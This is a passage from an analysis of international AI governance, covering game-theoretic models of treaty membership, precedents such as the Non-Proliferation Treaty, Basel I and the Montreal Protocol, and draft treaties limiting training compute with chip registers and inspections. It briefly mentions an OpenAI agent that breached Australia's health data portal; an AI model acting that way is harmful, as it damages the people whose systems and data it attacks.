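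The lack of incident warnings is the easiest of these gaps to close. Australia helped found Pax Silica and the network of safety institutes, and it signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Finnish-Norwegian call, but none of these gave it a right to be told about the OpenAI agent that breached its health data portal. American officials could warn it as a friend, or through intelligence channels the two countries have used for decades. Kenya also belongs to the network and signed the call, but it has no such relationship with the United States.

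## What makes other states join?

A state can benefit from an agreement without joining it. If the United States, China and a few others kept dangerous models off the market, Brazil would be safer too, whether or not it restricted its own companies. Those companies might also win customers that companies in the member states had turned away. An agreement's founders therefore have to make joining worth more than staying outside if they want more members. Founders of agreements on nuclear weapons, bank regulation and the ozone layer have done this.

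### Why voluntary agreements stay small

The economist Scott Barrett studied how large an agreement can become when nobody can force a state to sign. He set out the theory in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and gave a simpler version in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). The agreements he models are self-enforcing, meaning that members stay only because leaving would make them worse off.

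Suppose 20 identical states must each decide whether to hold back on some dangerous use of AI. A state that holds back loses 1 unit, and every state, including that one, gains 0.35. If *k* states hold back, each of them gets 0.35*k* − 1, and each of the others gets 0.35*k*. No state would hold back alone, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.35. If all 20 held back, each would get 20 × 0.35 − 1 = 6, or 120 in total.

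In Barrett's model, states first choose whether to sign. The signatories then decide together what is best for them as a group, while each outsider decides alone. If there were two signatories and both held back, each would get 2 × 0.35 − 1 = −0.30, so they would not hold back. With three, each would get 3 × 0.35 − 1 = 0.05. The agreement is therefore worth carrying out only if it has at least three members (1/0.35 = 2.86, rounded up).

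None of the three gains by leaving, because the other two would then stop holding back and the state that left would get nothing. A fourth state gets 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 if it stays out while the three hold back, but only 4 × 0.35 − 1 = 0.40 if it joins. So it stays out, as do the other 16, and the 20 states get 18 in total instead of the 120 they would get if all of them held back.

In the two-state game, the threat to race forever could deter cheating. That threat is much less believable among 20 states. Suppose one state cheats after the other 19 have promised to race in response. If the 19 keep holding back, each still gets 19 × 0.35 − 1 = 5.65, while racing would give them 0. They do better by overlooking the cheating, and the cheat can predict this. Barrett finds that if states can renegotiate to avoid carrying out a punishment, repeating the game does not help. With these payoffs, full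 cooperation is still possible among three states at most.

He also reaches the awkward conclusion that, in this model, wide cooperation is easiest when there is little to gain from it. If each state that held back gave every state only 0.06, the agreement would need 17 members to be worth carrying out, and 17 would sign. But even if all 20 states joined, each would gain just 0.20.

### When staying out has a price

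The result changes if outsiders lose something. Suppose each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.05, so that with *k* members it gets 0.30*k*. By joining, it would get 0.35(*k* + 1) − 1. Joining is better by

0.05*k* − 0.65,

which is zero when *k* is 13.

| Members already in | Outsider stays out, no penalty | Outsider stays out, with penalty | Outsider joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
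| 8 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.15 |
| 13 | 4.55 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 16 | 5.60 | 4.80 | 4.95 |
| 19 | 6.65 | 5.70 | 6.00 |

With 13 members, an outsider does equally well by joining or staying out, and Barrett assumes that a state joins if it is no worse off. With 14 or more members, an outsider is better off joining. Each new member also makes staying out worse for the remaining states, so they join too. Once all 20 states are in, none wants to leave.

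With fewer than 13 members, states do better by staying out. In an agreement with ten members, each gets 2.50 but could get 2.70 by leaving. An agreement that starts with three states will therefore not grow to 13 one state at a time, even though it would be stable at 20. A participation threshold can solve this problem. If the treaty takes effect only after 14 states have ratified it, the early ones risk nothing by ratifying. The fourteenth state then gets 3.90 if it joins and 0 if it doesn't, because the treaty would not take effect. A threshold of 13 would also work, but only if indifferent states choose to join.

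A high threshold alone would not be enough to make states join. If a treaty without penalties required all 20 states to join and one refused, the other 19 would gain by dropping the requirement and going ahead, and the state that refused could count on them to do so.

Rewards have the same effect as penalties in this calculation. If each member gained 0.05 from every other member, instead of outsiders losing it, the tipping point would still be 13, because only the difference between joining and staying out matters. *Earth stewardship* describes a climate change proposal of this kind by the economist William Nordhaus, in which members give one another trade benefits that outsiders do not get.

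But the tipping point depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.025 per member, it would be 26 states, more than there are in the example. A country that loses access to American chips but can buy Chinese ones might face a penalty that small.

### Where AI departs from the example

Barrett's model assumes that the states are identical, that everyone can see what they do, and that nobody can keep outsiders from enjoying the benefits of restraint. The example also assumes that members lose nothing by imposing penalties. Barrett acknowledges that real countries are not identical. AI is an extreme case, because the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity.

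Suppose that two of 20 states lead in AI. If a leader holds back, it loses 4 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. If any of the other 18 holds back, it loses 1 and gives every state only 0.1. If the two leaders hold back together, each gains 6 − 4 = 2, whereas one acting alone would have a net loss of 1. The leaders' joint restraint gives the 20 states a total net gain of 112, out of a possible 130 if all held back. The other 18 have no reason to join, but their absence makes little difference to the total.

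On these numbers, the case for a bilateral agreement is good as long as the leaders are far ahead. As followers catch up, their restraint becomes worth more than 0.1. In a weakest-link problem, the benefits of each state's restraint can't simply be added together.

Inequality also gives the leaders more leverage. In the earlier example of 20 states with equal costs and benefits, suppose the United States and China can each impose a loss of 0.30 on an outsider, while other members can still impose only 0.05. Once both leaders and one other state have joined, the penalty is 0.65, so the tipping point falls from 13 members to three. If only one leader joins, the tipping point is eight members. If the other leader compensates outsiders for their losses, there may be no tipping point.

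Racing makes it harder to get states to join an AI agreement than in the example. There, a state that stays out saves a net 0.65 however many others hold back. In a real race, the saving might grow as more states hold back, because the last developer still going could gain a lead over everyone else. The incentive to stay out would then be strongest when the agreement was nearly complete.

Persuading countries to join is easier in other parts of AI policy, because members can withhold incident warnings, testing help or early access to a defensive model from outsiders. Barrett excludes problems of this kind, such as trade agreements, from his model.

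He also argues that an agreement that can keep its members from leaving can keep them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member. For AI, this holds only if the other members notice the cheating, since a member that secretly trained a forbidden model would keep the benefits of membership while breaking its rules.

### Two rivals draft a nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a US-China text that others might join. On 24 August 1967, American and Soviet diplomats at a disarmament conference in Geneva submitted separate but identical drafts. They had not yet agreed on inspections, so they left that article blank. By January 1968 they had filled it in. They had also added stronger promises to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate disarmament, after other governments objected to the one-sided bargain.

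The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It first had to be ratified by 40 states plus the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, without which it would have been pointless. Most states that joined gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, which they were not pursuing, and got help with nuclear energy in return. The superpowers could also put pressure on their allies, who depended on them for protection. South Korea, for example, ratified in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to abandon work towards a bomb.

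India, Pakistan and Israel, three of the states that mattered most, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. France and China stayed out until 1992. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The five nuclear powers inside the treaty have not disarmed, which many other members regard as a broken promise. Still, nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them within about a decade. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with alliances and the cost of the weapons.

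*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. One of them contrasts the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. On this argument, Washington and Beijing will not produce an equivalent for AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

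That condition may be too strict. In 1968 the two superpowers disagreed about almost everything and kept building up their own arsenals. They needed to agree only that more nuclear states would be bad for both. The United States and China could plausibly agree that nobody should give terrorists a model that designs pathogens, without first settling how far ahead either may get.

### Access to banks

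The first international standard for bank capital began as an agreement between two countries. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose money. In January 1986, American regulators proposed that banks with riskier assets hold more capital. Many banks replied that foreign competitors without such a rule would undercut them, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Quarterly Review* (1987). That autumn the regulators set their proposal aside to work out a common one with the Bank of England.

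The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve wrote their agreement on bank capital for other countries to copy. They announced it on 8 January 1987, after about three months of talks. The notice in the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed the hope that Japan and the rest of the G10, a group of leading financial powers, could follow. It also acknowledged that the treatment of some risks was crude. The detailed text, the Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), named convergence among countries with major banking centres as its main purpose.

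Talks with Japan were already under way. In April 1987 a committee of supervisors from twelve countries took up the text. On 10 December, eleven months after the bilateral announcement, it published a draft for all twelve countries. The final version, known as Basel I, followed in July 1988. It had no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

The two founders had to make concessions. Japanese banks owned shares that had risen far above the price in their accounts. Japanese rules counted 70% of that hidden gain as capital, while American and British rules counted none of it. The twelve countries compromised on 45% and put it in a second tier, behind shareholders' equity, which everyone accepted as capital. This made the standard looser, but Japan probably would not have joined without the compromise.

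The founders had leverage because large Japanese and German banks needed to do business in both New York and London, and regulators could make it harder to operate there for a bank that did not meet their standard. The founders' own banks were also complaining about unequal rules, which gave them a domestic reason to press foreigners. American AI companies might put similar pressure on Washington if they had to test their models and their foreign competitors did not.

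In American Banker's *It's time for the US to withdraw from the Basel capital accords*, a former chairman of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation says the United States should never have signed the accords, and calls the standard a watered-down version approved by countries with generally weak rules. Basel I used such broad risk categories that banks could choose the riskiest assets in each, and the Basel Committee replaced it in 2004. Most of the countries that adopted Basel I had no part in writing it, and China got a seat on the committee only in 2009.

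The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, put more open pressure on outsiders. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, most of which had had no say in its standards. It asked banks in member countries to take special care with transactions involving those places, which made ordinary payments slower and more expensive.

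Russia was on the first list. It passed a money-laundering law in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and joined the Task Force in 2003. By October 2006 the list was empty. The Task Force now uses a "grey" list for countries under closer monitoring and a "black" list for the worst cases. Iran and North Korea, which American sanctions had already largely cut off from international banking, have remained on the black list for years. The lists have also done harm, because some banks stop serving poor countries or charities when checking them costs more than their business is worth.

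### Example and trade in environmental treaties

On 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop growing by around 2030. Before the announcement, American politicians had often pointed to China as a reason not to act, and China had pointed to the rich countries. The announcement weakened both excuses. It also described how duties should vary with national circumstances, and negotiators used almost the same words in the Paris Agreement of December 2015.

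The Paris Agreement could take effect only after ratification by at least 55 parties that produced at least 55% of the world's emissions. The United States and China joined together in September 2016. Their share of about 38% made the emissions threshold much easier to reach, and the agreement took effect two months later. Nearly every state has since joined, with Iran, Libya and Yemen the main exceptions.

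However, the Paris Agreement they joined is undemanding, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and global emissions have continued to rise. Barrett, who studied the agreement using an experimental game, told Inside Climate News that the game showed Paris fails to assure countries that others will do their part (*Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*).

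Earlier climate diplomacy also gives reason to doubt that states will follow an example. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recalls that the European Community offered in 1992 to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the tax. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it without adopting the policies needed to meet its limit, and its emissions in 2005 were about 30% above that limit. Barrett concludes that a treaty has to attract members, get them to comply and demand something substantial, all at once. The Paris Agreement meets only the first of these conditions.

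The Montreal Protocol has done far better. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* notes that 24 countries moved in 1987 to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty took effect in 1989, once it had at least 11 members that together used two-thirds of the world's supply. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, so a factory that moved to a non-member country to escape the limits would have lost most of its customers.

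China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because substitutes for CFCs were expensive. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay the extra costs of developing countries, which already had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty had 163 members by 1997, according to the OECD. Even so, a black market in CFCs developed in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

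Ozone was an easier problem than AI. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that substitutes for CFCs were available and that for most countries the benefits exceeded the costs. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The trade rules and the fund only had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving. A state asked to give up frontier AI has no substitute.

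Trade restrictions do not always persuade states to join, either. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, lists the Basel Convention on hazardous waste among the environmental treaties that restrict trade with non-members. The United States signed it in 1990 but has never ratified it. The convention lets members trade waste with outsiders under separate agreements, and American companies have used these to keep trading waste. A large country can often get such an exception, which then removes its reason to join.

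### Could the United States and China be such a core?

| Case | What outsiders stood to lose | What joiners got | Could later members change the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Allies' support and nuclear trade | Help with nuclear energy; a promise of disarmament talks | Yes, before signing |
| Basel I | Easy access to New York and London | Banks that foreign regulators would trust | The other ten committee members could; most countries could not |
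| Paris Agreement | Little besides reputation | Freedom to set their own targets; some climate finance | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in CFCs and products that used them | Money and extra time | Yes |
| Financial Action Task Force | Cheap links to foreign banks | Removal from the list | Mostly not |

In each case the founders first agreed on a rule that other countries could adopt as it stood or with changes. They also offered joiners something, though the Task Force mainly offered relief from pressure. Leverage over outsiders made the difference between Paris, which has many members but is weak, and the arrangements that changed what reluctant countries did. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking also reached the G20 within two months without any leverage, but accepting it required very little of most governments.

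Washington and Beijing do not yet have a text that other states could join, but they could write the rules for their incident channel so that others can use them. A common definition of a serious incident and a standard form for reporting one would work as well for Kenya as for China. If the definition mentioned only American and Chinese targets, the two governments would have to renegotiate it for every new member.

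Together, the United States and China could put strong pressure on a country that let its developers ignore the rules by refusing to sell it chips, computing time or their best models. They would need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to help restrict chips. But Washington currently uses most of its leverage against China, and a country that one power cuts off can turn to the other. In the 20-state example, competition like this can halve the penalty and eliminate the tipping point.

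The leverage also depends on what the two governments ask for. Refusing to sell chips hurts a country that wants to train frontier models but has little effect on one that only wants to let people download last year's models. The two governments could therefore enforce a limit on large training runs more easily than a rule about publishing weights.

The two powers have plenty to offer states that join. Most governments cannot test a frontier model themselves and would want to be warned of an agent attacking their hospitals. The two powers could share test results and warnings with little sacrifice. But withholding warnings would be a poor way to press other states to join, because an agent that spreads through Brazilian computers can then attack American ones. Chips and early access to defensive tools make better rewards, because withholding them from one country does less damage to the others.

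India would be hard to persuade. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it thought the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else. A US-China limit that froze the present ranking of AI developers would invite the same objection, and India has the engineers to act on it. To answer that objection, the United States and China would have to accept limits on themselves that other countries could check, or allow those countries to catch up to an agreed level. Either would be difficult to get through a US Congress that worries about losing the country's lead.

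Zheng Lefeng suggested that the two countries agree on red lines and then promote them more widely. On this evidence, that approach is realistic for incident reporting and for a few forms of misuse that almost no government wants. It is much less realistic for slowing down development, because the two countries have no rule of their own to offer.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose building leverage into the agreement itself. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

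The model for getting other states to join is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits each country's oversight of its airlines but cannot punish countries. The United States can ban a country's airlines from US airports if it finds the country does not meet the agency's standards, and the European Union and China have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to supervise them properly.

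To earn an AI certificate, a country might have to license the development and release of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would do the licensing, so companies would not have to open their laboratories to an international inspector. A country too small to have a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, and would then only have to impose the penalties. Trager and colleagues would reserve some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and others for countries without an advanced AI industry.

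In a stricter version, a country would also have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Each new member would then automatically make staying out less attractive, as in the 20-state example, without anyone needing the political will to punish an outsider. Trager and colleagues warn that the reverse could also happen, with one important market's exit setting off others. This is possible in the 20-state example. If seven states left together, each of the remaining 13 would get 3.55 by staying and 3.60 by leaving.

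One proposal is for a small group of states to start while a summit of all states agrees on the structure within six months. Because the small group could go ahead alone, it would put some pressure on the summit. Similarly, an agreement between the United States and Britain sped up the Basel I talks, which had been going on for years.

The import ban is the weakest part of the plan. A customs officer cannot see which model helped to design a pump or write the software in a car. Aviation rules are easier to enforce because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and an inspector can see which airline it belongs to. Barrett describes a similar problem with taxing imports for their carbon emissions, since producing two identical goods from the same country may have caused very different emissions. An import ban would also do nothing about an uncertified country's open-weight models, which anyone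 can download for free. The chip restrictions are easier to apply, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them.

Members would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett doubts that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty would be credible or seem legitimate, but his example from world trade is more encouraging. In 2003, after the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start. The Europeans wanted to carry out their threat, and the Americans never considered leaving the WTO. An AI organisation could not expect that much loyalty until its members had something comparable to lose.

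Countries also lack a common standard to certify against. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all of the twenty regulate the same four functions in similar terms but differ on almost everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold that triggers the rules. Singapore defines it by the kind of content a model produces. These differences make a common standard harder to reach but not impossible, since the twelve countries behind Basel I also started with twelve definitions of capital and needed only a minimum that all could accept.

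Trager and colleagues recognise that a fixed compute threshold would also go out of date. At the faster rate in the earlier cost example, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer need a licence three years later, even in a fully certified country.

Hatz reports the political objection to plans like this one and to "Chips for Peace", a similar plan that would combine domestic safety rules with shared benefits and restrict supplies to outsiders. The objection is that a club of advanced countries that controls the inputs may deepen the divide between countries that have the technology and those that do not. Reserved board seats would strengthen that objection. Funding for poorer members, which made a big difference to the Montreal Protocol, would partly answer it.

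China is a more immediate difficulty. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for buying advanced chips but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons. The United States could certify that China regulates its AI companies properly and still refuse to sell it the chips. Joining would then require China to accept foreign audits without getting the main reward, so China would be more likely to stay out and supply other countries that stayed out.

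## What would a broader agreement have to say?

Governments have not yet negotiated a treaty that would limit which AI models developers may build, but researchers have written several drafts. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers fear that AI much more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. Its 15 articles would stop large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but different voting rules.

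*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train models of any size as long as public auditors found the risk acceptable. Other researchers want middle powers to start a coalition without the United States or China, then use trade restrictions to press both countries to join.

A framework convention would be the most gradual approach. States would first agree on goals and institutions, then add detailed duties in later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas prefer this approach because a separate treaty for every AI problem could fragment the law.

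| | MIRI agreement | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Middle-power coalition | Framework convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential members | The US and China first, then nearly all states | The US and China | Middle powers; the US and China join later, under pressure | As many states as possible |
| Conduct covered | Training, AI research, chip production and chip use | Development of large models, civilian or military | Development of superintelligence by anyone | Many subjects, including safety, research and shared benefits |
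| Compute threshold | Approval from 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | AI safety institutes choose it | Adopts limits from a text such as MIRI's | Left to protocols |
| Revision | The US and China, by consensus | The institutes | Follows the text it adopts | New protocols |
| Verification | Chip register, inspections, checks on computation | Audits, reports from cloud companies, inspections | Follows the text it adopts | Villalobos and Maas want methods and an institution named at the start |
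| Answer to a breach | From extra monitoring to military strikes | Member states must pause the project | From export controls to embargoes | Left to protocols |
| Exit | 12 months' notice; the state gives up its large chip clusters | No clause | A state that left would face the restrictions on outsiders | Depends on the text |

### Which states can it not do without?

Any agreement to control frontier AI needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a joint pause might last a couple of years before a company in another country caught up, slightly longer than the 8 to 20 months in the earlier follower example.

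The next states to include are those that supply chips, as with a two-state pause. The MIRI draft would put monitors in the factories that make processors and fast memory, and in the plants that package and assemble them. It would also restrict sales of the machines those factories use. These suppliers may matter less as China develops its own supply chain.

States that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, matter because inspectors would need their permission to enter. Publishers of open-weight models are harder to list. A ban on large training runs would prevent new frontier models from appearing anywhere, but a university in almost any country could still publish a smaller model.

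The number of members is a poor guide to what an agreement covers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a hypothetical agreement signed by China and all NATO members. Its 33 members would include the Netherlands and France but not Taiwan, South Korea, India, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. A participation threshold based on chip production and computing capacity would be more useful than one based on the number of signatories.

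### Taiwan

Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China, which claims it as its own territory, would almost certainly refuse to let it sign as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest working around this with an AI arrangement similar to the one for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. The government in Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, a year before Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations, and most governments no longer count Taiwan as a party. Taiwan still considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

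This would be harder for chips than for reactors. Article VI of their draft requires parties to presume against selling chipmaking machines to anyone outside the agreement. Read literally, it could cut TSMC off from ASML's machines unless the parties treated Taiwan as a member. If they did, each sale would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which starts with two members, the United States and China, so China could block new equipment for Taiwan's factories.

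Article IV also requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs in person, so Taiwan would have to admit Chinese officials to its data centres. A drafter could specify inspectors from other countries for Taiwan and automatic approval for machines that replace old ones, but China would then have to give up powers there that it held everywhere else.

### What the limits would cover

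Article IV of the MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Post-training, which includes any further training of an existing model, is limited to 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The ban would affect more than the largest companies. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times the computation the limit allows, and Apertus, the Swiss public model, with about six times. Scher and colleagues, who describe their numbers as guesses, set the limit this low because nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do, and because better algorithms will let developers achieve more with the same computation.

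Other proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, one H100 chip would reach 10²¹ in 12 days, so inspectors would have to watch individual chips. Sixteen H100s would take 20 years to reach 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Unlike the MIRI ban, these rules let developers continue past the threshold but require them to report or test their models, so the thresholds are not directly comparable.

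The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses a compute threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny. Public institutes would test each large model during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. Tests can reveal dangers but cannot rule them out, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe.

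The proposed provisions set two different standards of proof. The institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", but states must pause development if the institutes determine that it does. An institute that was unsure would not know what to do. A treaty would have to settle this, since uncertainty may be the most common result.

If an agreement limited only computation, models could still improve through better methods. Scher and colleagues put this improvement at threefold a year, the slower rate in the earlier cost example. They add that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Article VIII of their draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular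 applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a government to keep track of. They admit that a few people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

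The draft also depends on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research themselves. If they could, according to the draft, the rules would have to cover how people use models as well as how they train them. If Amodei is right that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, this may already be necessary. None of these limits would take away models that criminals already have. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than 10²² FLOP, so anyone could still do it without permission.

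### From counting chips to checking calculations

Verification under the MIRI draft starts with an inventory. Article V gives each party 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site and submit a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Parties update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

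Inspectors then compare the register with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. If the records showed 500,000 chips in a country that had declared 450,000, its government would have to account for the other 50,000. Smuggling complicates this comparison, and Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already reached China illegally. Even a small share of the world's chips could be dangerous if nobody knew where they were, because 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours.

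The agreement would also need ways to find hidden data centres. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the heat they give off and the substations that supply them. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which need similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned them into data centres. They would also interview the engineers who install cooling systems. Parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

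A government that still suspects a site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But under Article X the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft requires a majority vote of a 15-member council. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the American and Chinese intelligence services, which would probably find large sites but could easily miss small ones.

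Finally, inspectors have to find out what the declared chips are computing. Running an existing model for customers is legal, while training a new one may not be. Training requires many chips to exchange results constantly, whereas running an existing model requires much less communication between chips. Slow connections can therefore make large training runs impractical while leaving the chips useful for running existing models.

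Operators would also declare the work their chips had done, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results matched. Cameras and power meters would help reveal undeclared work. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, Article VII would require the operator to switch it off. Monitoring devices inside the chips could replace many inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable state.

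The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would rely more on ordinary business records. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computation each customer used, and governments would trace chips through customs and financial data. Scholefield and colleagues consider such records the most feasible method of verification and devices in the chips the least feasible.

### What inspectors could no longer find

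Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a developer wants to finish in 100 days. The MIRI draft assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. This is 2.5 times the speed in the earlier cost example because the draft assumes less precise arithmetic. At that speed, the developer needs about 11,600 chips. If the computation required falls by two-thirds each year, so does the number of chips.

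| Years later | H100s needed | Best ways to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,600 | Satellites, sales records, informants |
| 2 | 1,290 | Sales records and informants; satellites become less reliable |
| 4 | 143 | Owners' own reports, informants, undercover purchases |
| 6 | 16 | Few, and the owner does not have to declare them |

After six years the developer could use a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues hope their research ban would slow this decline. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Under their timetable, the smallest clusters would be registered in the second year, although Article V allows only 120 days.

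Governments could lower the limit further, but they would eventually have to monitor personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. An agreement that limits computation would therefore be effective only for a time, and how long depends largely on whether the research ban works.

### The cost of each extra party

Each new member brings more sites for inspectors to visit. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections per party per year, so the maximum would rise from 40 a year with two parties to 2,000 with 100. The real increase would be smaller, because the first two parties have most of the computing capacity. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

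Leaked secrets may be a bigger problem than money. A developer seeking approval for a medium-sized run would have to show its training code and data. Suppose each government with access has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 2% with two governments, 14% with 15 and 63% with 100. A leak would hurt the developer and could weaken the agreement, because an outsider that learned a better method would need fewer chips to train an equally capable model.

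The drafts differ on who sees what inspectors learn. In the MIRI agreement, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China. This limits the number of governments that see the information, but a French or Korean company would have to show its methods to the governments of its strongest competitors. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, an international agency keeps the information to itself unless it finds a violation. It then gives all the parties enough information to judge for themselves. Members would have to trust the agency's staff, but most governments would never see the code.

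Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to accept one another's results. This arrangement protects secrets well, but the United States would then have to rely on a Chinese evaluation of a Chinese model, and China has no single official institute to carry it out.

### Who can change the limits?

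In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower a compute threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, where any member can veto it. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

But a veto can also weaken a limit by preventing it from being lowered. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to 10²² in a little over four years to keep blocking the same capabilities. If Washington and Beijing could not agree to lower it, the limit would stay at 10²⁴ and allow more capable models every year. Even an agreed cut to 10²² would be hard to enforce, because 16 undeclared H100s can perform that much computation in about a week.

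The Executive Council can also amend the whole agreement, and its amendments bind every party. Other members may suggest changes and attend a conference every three years, but they have no vote. If Brazil signed, it could later be bound by terms that weren't in the agreement it signed.

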